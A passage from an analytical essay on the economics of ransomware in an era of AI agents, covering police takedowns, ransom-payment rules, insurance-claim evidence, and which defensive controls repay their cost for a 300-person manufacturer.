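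Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, tried a voluntary delay instead. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it held back the model's files for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen the safeguards. It then published the files. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A two-week delay is a very small burden on the public, but it gives little protection to a company that takes a month to install updates.

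Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that limits on closed models no longer contain dangerous hacking ability. This is nearly right for companies like the kitchen-fittings maker, but it goes too far for better-defended networks, where keeping the strongest models from criminals for half a year gives defenders time to fix flaws. However, nobody can withdraw the models already available, so new restrictions can only slow further improvement.

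### What happens after a takedown

The best measurements of the effects of police action come from attack-for-hire services, websites that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic for a fee. Researchers can count these attacks week by week, which is much harder for ransomware. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that taking down a single service reduced attacks only briefly. A coordinated FBI operation in December 2018 reduced them by about a third for at least ten weeks.

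In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied a larger international operation that began in December 2022. The first wave of seizures cut attacks by 20–40%, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most, and a second wave made little difference. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors.

LockBit recovered in a similar way. Police took over its systems in February 2024, and it had a new leak site within a week. But in May, Britain's National Crime Agency, which had led the operation, reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73% and its number of affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69. Chainalysis found that payments to the group fell by about 79% in the second half of the year. LockBit still managed to release a new version of its software in September 2025.

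Many affiliates changed groups. RansomHub, which appeared in the same month as the takedown, took in people from LockBit and its collapsed rival BlackCat. Total ransom payments still fell in 2024, which suggests that switching hurt affiliates, though victims' growing reluctance to pay probably contributed to the fall.

Operation Endgame targeted an earlier stage, the malware that criminals use to get into computers and install other programs. In May 2024, Europol announced that police had taken down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 internet domains. A second round a year later took down about 300 servers. These figures measure the size of the operation, not its effect on crime. Researchers saw Bumblebee, a target of the first round, in use again by October 2024, and DanaBot, a target of the second, returned after about six months.

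The average price of footholds kept falling after Operation Endgame, though a shortage should have raised it. This doesn't prove that the operation failed, because the flood of poor logins could have lowered the average, but it gives no sign of a lasting shortage.

A takedown hurts an affiliate partly through lost working time. At the earlier estimate of $1,200 earned per week, a lost month costs about $4,800. Spread over the year's other 48 weekly attempts, that is $100 each, or 4% of what an attempt costs. This leaves out the fear of arrest, which is hard to price and may matter much more. Police action also costs legitimate businesses almost nothing beyond the taxes that pay for it.

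Agents would make some of the rebuilding after a police takedown easier, since they could set up servers, rewrite software and replace the people who did post-exploitation work. But LockBit and the attack-for-hire services rebuilt their sites within days without much help from AI. They had more trouble winning back customers and affiliates, who had reason to fear that police were watching, and an agent can't restore that trust. Agents may matter more by reducing the number of affiliates a crew needs. A smaller crew would recover faster, but arresting its one or two skilled members could end it, whereas a large group can replace them.

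### Rules on paying ransoms

In July 2025 the British government said it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, including hospitals, local councils and schools. Other victims would have to tell the government before paying, so that officials could warn them if the money might go to a group under sanctions. The government also planned to require victims to report attacks. The proposals still needed legislation at that point.

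Australia has no general ban on ransom payments but requires some organisations to report them. Since 30 May 2025, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million, and certain operators of critical infrastructure, have had to report a ransom payment within 72 hours of making it. Paying a group under sanctions may still be a crime. The fittings company could normally pay in either country, but it would have to give notice before paying in Britain and report the payment afterwards in Australia.

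There is little evidence on whether banning ransom payments works. North Carolina and Florida stopped their public bodies from paying in 2021 and 2022, but attacks on public bodies continued in both states. In 2024 RansomHub published data that it said came from Florida's health department, which the law prevented from paying. There might have been more attacks without the bans, so the continued attacks don't show that bans have no effect. Intruders who attack any organisation that is easy to break into may also not know a particular state's law. A national ban would be better publicised, but if it covered only public bodies, criminals might turn to private firms like the fittings company.

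If a rule lowered the payment rate, it would hurt crews both with and without agents, because they collect from the same victims. The next table shows the smallest ransom that makes an attempt worthwhile for each kind of crew, using the middle estimate and changing one thing at a time. The sizes of the changes are assumptions.

| What changes | Crew without an agent | Crew with an agent |
|---|---|---|
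| Nothing | $55,000 | $37,000 |
| Blocking ruins one agent-run attempt in four | $55,000 | $49,000 |
| Police action doubles the price of access | $70,000 | $52,000 |
| Half as many victims pay | $110,000 | $73,000 |

At last year's median ransom of about $60,000, halving the payment rate cuts the expected income from each attempt by roughly $1,330, with or without an agent. The crew without an agent goes from a profit of $200 to a loss of more than $1,100, and the crew with one goes from a profit of about $1,000 to a loss of $300. Switching to an open-weight model wouldn't help either of them much, since even a free agent would save only $168. To make a profit, they would have to find richer victims or make more serious threats.

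Much of the harm from a strict ban on ransom payments would fall on victims. A firm without working backups might go bankrupt if it couldn't buy the key to its data, and a hospital might have to cancel treatment. Some victims would pay secretly, which would leave them open to further blackmail and keep the police from learning about the attack. A general ban would therefore be hard to justify until most small firms can recover without paying.

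Mandatory reporting takes a victim a few hours of paperwork. It takes no money from criminals directly, but it could help police trace payments while the money is still moving. If governments published the number and size of payments by company size, it could also provide the missing evidence on whether agents are drawing criminals towards smaller victims. Australia's turnover threshold leaves out many of the firms for which a $5,000 ransom is most plausible, so a short, anonymous report from those firms would be useful.

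## Which defensive controls repay their cost

The company that makes kitchen fittings can't arrest intruders or ban their AI accounts, but it can decide what security to buy. The usual rule for that decision starts from the expected annual loss, which is the yearly probability of an incident multiplied by its average cost. A control is worth buying if it reduces that loss by more than it costs per year:

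probability × loss × share of the loss prevented > yearly cost

Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost it $500,000. Its expected annual loss is $10,000. A control that halves the risk is worth $5,000 a year, so the company shouldn't pay $8,000 a year for it. If agents double the risk to 4%, the same control is worth $10,000 a year, which is more than its price. The control breaks even at a risk of 3.2%.

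This assumes that the control works as well against agents as it did against people. If agents double the risk but the control now prevents only 40% of the loss, it is worth $8,000 and the company breaks even.

Insurance claims suggest that $10,000 is a reasonable starting figure for the expected annual loss of a manufacturer with 300 employees. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* reports on customers of the insurer Coalition. Among those with revenue below $25 million, 1.21% made a claim in a year and the average loss was $77,000, so the expected annual loss was about $930. Among those with revenue above $100 million, 5.72% made a claim and the average loss was $268,000, so the expected annual loss was about $15,300. The manufacturer probably falls between these two groups.

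Those figures include fraud and other claims, so 2% may be high for ransomware alone at an average company. But manufacturers made ransomware claims at 2.2 times the average rate in At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 100,000 policy years of an insurer's data. The average ransomware claim in the report was $508,000.

### Companies that buy security are different

The share of losses a control prevents is much harder to measure. A company that buys a good security product probably also trains its staff and replaces old computers, so it would have had fewer incidents anyway. Comparing it with a careless company attributes the whole difference in incidents to the product.

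The bias can also run the other way. Companies buy security after an attack, so data collected afterwards can make security products appear to increase the risk of one. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 American organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones that had not reported any. In 2018 the two groups had nearly the same security products. By 2022 the victims had products in an average of 1.91 of four core categories, compared with 1.37 for the others.

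Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, found this misleading pattern in a survey of Israeli firms, where those with more controls reported more incidents. To get round it, they used an instrumental variable, something that affects how many controls a firm has but, ideally, affects incidents only through those controls. Their variable was whether a firm had fully implemented government security guidance from 2017. Firms that had done so probably adopted more of their controls before the period in which the survey counted incidents.

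Averages from the 993 firms that knew of the guidance illustrate the method. Those that fully implemented it had 15.8 of 20 controls on average, and 42% had to handle an incident in the past year. The others had 14.7 controls on average, and 49% had an incident. Dividing the seven-point difference by the 1.1 extra controls gives a reduction of about six percentage points per control. The full analysis also accounts for size, industry and other things that attract attackers. For the riskiest large firms, adopting six basic controls (strong passwords, updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, supported software and encryption) cut the probability of an incident from 80% to 42%.

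This is the best evidence that ordinary controls work at all, but it doesn't show which of the six were responsible. "Incidents" also included attempts that the firm had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the firms with incidents reported any harm. Firms that follow 140 pages of guidance may also be careful in ways the survey didn't ask about, in which case the method still overstates the controls' effect.

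The same problem affects the evidence for Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies organisations with five basic kinds of protection. The technology ministry's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites insurance data from 2022 in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. A minister later gave a figure of 92% in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. However, The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations had a certificate, so certified organisations are an unusual group.

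The evaluation surveyed 606 current or former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never joined. Users were more worried about attacks, and thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the certificate. If such organisations would have made half as many claims as others anyway, the controls would have reduced their claims from 50% of the normal rate to 20%. That would be a cut of 60% instead of 80%, which is still large for basic measures. A better estimate could come from comparing claims before and after joining for the 35% of users who joined mainly because government contracts required it.

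### Ranking the controls

The ranking below is a judgement of how strong the evidence is that each control leads to fewer or smaller losses. It leaves out price, and including it would change the order.

| Control | Stage it affects | Evidence | Does an agent weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt patching of exposed devices | Entry | Strong, and repeated across studies | Yes, if updates are slow |
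| 2. Phishing-resistant sign-in | Entry, some lateral movement | Very strong for accounts, weaker for organisations | Very little |
| 3. Monitored detection | Exploration to encryption | Fairly strong, but partly from sellers | Yes, by leaving less time to respond |
| 4. Limited administrator rights | Gaining privileges, lateral movement | A large but unadjusted difference in claims | Only where old accounts remain |
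| 5. Offline, tested backups | Encryption and extortion | Moderate, for smaller losses | No, if the agent can't reach them |
| 6. Network separation | Lateral movement | Mainly reasoning from how intrusions work | Only where connections remain |

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviewed 18 studies of real organisations and found that reducing what is exposed to attack was consistently the most effective measure, followed by fast patching. Virtual private network (VPN) devices are exposed because they let employees connect to the office from outside. Attackers got in through them in 73% of the insurer At-Bay's 2025 ransomware cases with a known entry point, up from 38% in 2023. A third of its ransomware claims started with devices from one manufacturer, SonicWall.

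A company can also avoid some of this patching by getting rid of the device. In At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025), businesses running a VPN on their own premises were nearly four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with a cloud-based VPN or none. Other old equipment at these businesses may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because so many attacks start at the VPN device itself.

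The size of the benefit from patching is less certain. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched companies' questionnaires with a year of claims from 2020–21. For each control, it divided the likelihood of a claim or reported incident among companies without the control by the likelihood among those with it. The ratio was 2.19 for aiming to patch high-severity flaws within seven days, but only 1.57 for critical flaws, which are worse. Patching therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference between companies. Only 24% had the stricter policy, compared with 53% for critical flaws alone, and companies that strict are probably careful in other ways too.

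Taking seven days to install a fix is also slow now that most attacks on flaws with published demonstration code come within 48 hours and agents can write exploits cheaply. The fittings company should install fixes for its remote-access device the same day, but can leave the office printers until the end of the month.

#### Signing in

Phishing-resistant sign-in uses a physical key, or a similar function built into a computer or phone, that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect a code for a criminal to use. The best measurements concern second factors in general. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied Microsoft's commercial accounts over five months of 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions, and the researchers used the results to estimate the share of all accounts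 that intruders had taken over. The rate was 0.0079% with a second factor and 1.0071% without one, a reduction of 99.22%.

The study also covered 7,861 accounts protected by a second factor where attackers had the password and tried to use it. The second factor stopped 98.6% of these attacks. It failed 1.66% of the time when the code came by text message and about 1% with Microsoft's app. The study has no separate result for physical keys.

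In Marsh McLennan's claims data, by contrast, companies without broad use of a second factor were only 1.44 times as likely to have an incident as those with it. One likely reason is that an intruder needs just one unprotected account. If the fittings company has 300 accounts, each with Microsoft's rates of takeover and independent of the others, an intruder has a 95% chance of taking over at least one in five months without a second factor. Protecting all 300 cuts this to about 2%, but overlooking ten raises it to nearly 12%. Sophos found that a second factor was missing where it mattered in 59% of 661 cases it handled.

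Marsh's newer *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) associates phishing-resistant methods with only a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than other second factors. The fittings company would therefore gain mainly by no longer relying on passwords alone. An agent with a stolen password can't sign in without the key, however many times it tries. It might instead use a stolen session in which the employee has already signed in, and DLA Piper notes that thieves frequently bypass second factors this way in email break-ins. A key also doesn't help if a flaw in the remote-access device lets intruders in without signing in.

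#### Detection with somebody watching

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software looks for signs of an attack on individual computers. Marsh found that each additional 25% of computers covered was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions multiply, going from a quarter of computers to all of them would be associated with a 27% lower likelihood. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) also reports that companies did better still when the software could block suspicious activity instead of only reporting it.

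Most of Marsh's clients already have endpoint detection and response (EDR). According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), adoption rose from 82% to 91% between the 2023 and 2025 reports, and the difference between companies is now how well they use it. At-Bay's insurance claims support this. The ransomware group Akira accounted for more than 40% of its ransomware claims in 2025, and 60% of Akira's victims had leading EDR products. The only ones that avoided full encryption also had people monitoring their systems around the clock.

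At-Bay sells such monitoring, and says that none of its monitoring customers made an Akira claim. How much this shows depends on how many customers it had. If 1% of similar companies made an Akira claim, a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of having none even if monitoring were useless, and a group of 300 would have a 5% chance. The result is encouraging, but it would be much more informative alongside the number of customers exposed to Akira.

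#### Limiting the damage inside

Companies that didn't control employees' administrator rights on their own computers were 2.92 times as likely to have an incident in Marsh McLennan's data, the second-largest difference of any control. But only 35% had the control, and the comparison doesn't adjust for anything else they did. (The largest ratio, 5.58, was for automatically enforcing secure settings, which 96% of companies did. It compares nearly everybody with an odd 4%.)

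Removing unnecessary access rights takes away what an intruder looks for after getting in. This also helps against agents, though an agent that tries every password it finds is more likely than a hurried person to discover a forgotten administrator account.

Network separation means dividing a network so that, for example, a computer in sales can't connect to the machines that run the factory. Marsh McLennan doesn't list it separately among its 12 main controls, so we can't tell from those claims how much it helps. It should help because an intruder who can't reach the servers can't encrypt them. An agent can't cross a barrier that the equipment enforces, but it can search cheaply for a connection somebody left open. The intruder in the British schools case got around separation by linking the schools' account systems, so a company has to separate its administrator accounts as well as its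 networks.

Backups, by contrast, reduce the loss after an attack has succeeded. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study in which organisations with backups paid ransoms about as often as those without. Organisations that were actually able to recover paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for those that weren't, and paid 38% of the original demand rather than 54%. If those shares of the demand cover only victims who paid, the average payment across all victims falls from 45% of the demand to 25%. Whether an organisation can recover depends partly on how bad the attack was, but the comparison suggests why testing matters, since a company that has never restored its files may discover during an attack that it can't.

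Insurers also give backups some credit for the fall in payments. Coalition (2026) reports that a record 86% of its customers refused to pay in 2025. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026) reports that average payments by customers of the insurer Cowbell fell by about 44% between 2022 and 2025. Cowbell attributes this partly to better preparation and partly to its own negotiators. But backups can't undo the theft of data. According to Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), 70% of its ransomware claims involved both theft and encryption, and these cost an average of $302,000, twice as much as encryption alone.

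### What the controls cost

The next table compares an office of 25 people with the fittings company. The prices and hours are assumptions that a company should replace with its own figures. They include staff time at $50 an hour, one $30 security key per person every five years, and $10 per computer per month for an outside firm to monitor the network. The last two columns show how much of the fittings company's expected annual loss a control must prevent to pay for itself.

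| Control | 25 people, per year | 300 people, per year | Must prevent, if expected loss is $10,000 | If it is $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching exposed devices | 12 hours = $600 | 72 hours = $3,600 | 36% | 18% |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | $150 + 5 hours = $400 | $1,800 + 40 hours = $3,800 | 38% | 19% |
| Monitored detection | $3,000 + 5 hours = $3,250 | $36,000 + 80 hours = $40,000 | Can't pay | Can't pay |
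| Limited administrator rights | 5 hours = $250 | 60 hours = $3,000 | 30% | 15% |
| Offline, tested backups | $300 + 6 hours = $600 | $3,000 + 48 hours = $5,400 | 54% | 27% |
| Network separation | $100 + 4 hours = $300 | $2,000 + 60 hours = $5,000 | 50% | 25% |

At $10,000, patching, better sign-in and limited administrator rights are likely to repay their cost. Backups and separation would each have to prevent half of the loss to do so, which is a lot to expect from either. At $20,000, all five cheaper controls look worthwhile when considered separately.

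The savings overlap, however. If two controls each halve the risk, the first saves $5,000 of a $10,000 expected loss and the second saves only $2,500, because only $5,000 of expected loss remains. Together the five cheaper controls cost $20,800, more than the expected loss even after it doubles, so the company has to choose among them. It should start with sign-in and its remote-access device, since most ransomware attacks begin there, then restrict administrator rights. I would put backups next despite their higher price, because a company that couldn't survive losing $500,000 shouldn't treat a 2% chance of that loss as equivalent to a certain bill of $10,000, as the rule does.

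Round-the-clock monitoring is the hardest control to justify, although the evidence for it is fairly strong. If it prevented 60% of the loss, the company would need an expected annual loss of about $67,000 to recover the $40,000 cost. A 4% annual risk of an attack costing $1.7 million, the average recovery cost that Sophos reports, would just meet that threshold. A company with a smaller expected loss can instead let its existing EDR software block attacks automatically, which adds little expense but causes occasional false alarms.

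The 25-person office has an expected annual loss of about $930 on Coalition's figures. With At-Bay's average claim of $180,000 for companies of that size, the expected loss would be about $2,200 at the same claim rate. The five cheaper controls cost $2,150 in total, so the office can justify one or two of them from its own losses, but not all five.

### How much to spend altogether

Economists often approach the total budget with a model that Gordon and Loeb published in 2002. It assumes that each extra dollar spent on security reduces risk by less than the one before. In one version, a company with an expected annual loss of E that spends z on security has a total cost of

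E × e^(−kz) + z

where k measures how quickly spending reduces the risk. The cheapest total comes from spending z = ln(kE) ÷ k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(kE) ÷ kE, which can never exceed 1/e, or about 37%. Gordon and Loeb found the same limit for another family of curves.

For a company with an expected loss of $10,000, the limit is about $3,700. If every $2,000 halves the remaining risk, the best budget is slightly less, about $3,600. If the expected loss doubles, one more halving is worth paying for, which raises the best budget by $2,000 to about $5,600. So even if agents double the risk, the company shouldn't necessarily double its security budget.

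The $8,000 control from the first example exceeds the limit, at 40% of a $20,000 expected loss, yet it saves $10,000. The limit doesn't apply here because the model assumes a company can buy security a dollar at a time, while this control does nothing until the company has paid the full price. Hajizada and colleagues make a related criticism, that the model treats security as a single financial decision and ignores the particular products.

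The model also assumes that the company cares only about its average loss, that attackers don't respond to its defences, and that nobody else suffers from a break-in. A company may sensibly spend more than 37% if a break-in could bankrupt it or if its customers would bear much of the harm. The limit is most useful for spotting large overspending, such as $40,000 a year to prevent an average annual loss of $10,000.

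### Purchases that make sense whatever agents do

Secure sign-in, fast patching of exposed devices and fewer administrator rights make sense under all three views of agents. If agents have removed the skill barrier, these controls stop beginners as well as experts. If skill was never the main constraint, companies already needed them. If defenders gain as much as intruders, small companies still have to install the better software. Tested backups also make sense for any company that couldn't survive losing its files.

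Whether network separation and round-the-clock monitoring repay their cost depends more on how widely attackers adopt agents. At the fittings company, separation has to prevent half of a $10,000 expected loss to pay for itself, but only a quarter of a $20,000 one. Monitoring would pay for itself only if attacks became much more frequent or each one caused a much larger loss. The company can wait for better evidence before buying either, provided it checks each year whether insurers are seeing more attacks on firms of its size. An increase would justify the purchase whether or not agents caused it.

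### Who should pay for small organisations

The argument for outside help is that a break-in also hurts customers, patients and suppliers, and the victim has little reason to consider their losses. In a model in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, requiring every defender to spend at least 2% of its resources on security gave better results than letting each decide how much to spend, even when each made the best choice for itself. Insurance helped little. But a minimum budget doesn't ensure that a small office spends the money well, and *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* argues that requiring specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk, because so much depends on how organisations run them.

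Manufacturers should be the first to pay for security controls. A maker of remote-access devices can install updates automatically and require secure sign-in by default. Large companies that require their suppliers to have security certificates could also help the smallest suppliers pay for the controls. DSIT found that 15% of Cyber Essentials users already impose such a requirement. Insurers have a reason to subsidise security keys, because the keys cost them little compared with a claim, but a customer may switch to a competitor the following year, and the competitor would then benefit.

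Public money makes most sense for small organisations such as clinics and schools, where an attack harms people who had no say in the security budget. Providing the five cheaper controls to a thousand 25-person clinics would cost about $2.2 million a year. At-Bay's average ransomware claim for companies with less than $25 million in revenue is $422,000, so the programme would have to prevent about five such attacks a year to pay for itself. That is a demanding target, because Coalition's claim rate implies only about 12 claims of any kind a year from a thousand such organisations. The programme would be easier to justify if the government also counted the treatment that patients would otherwise miss.
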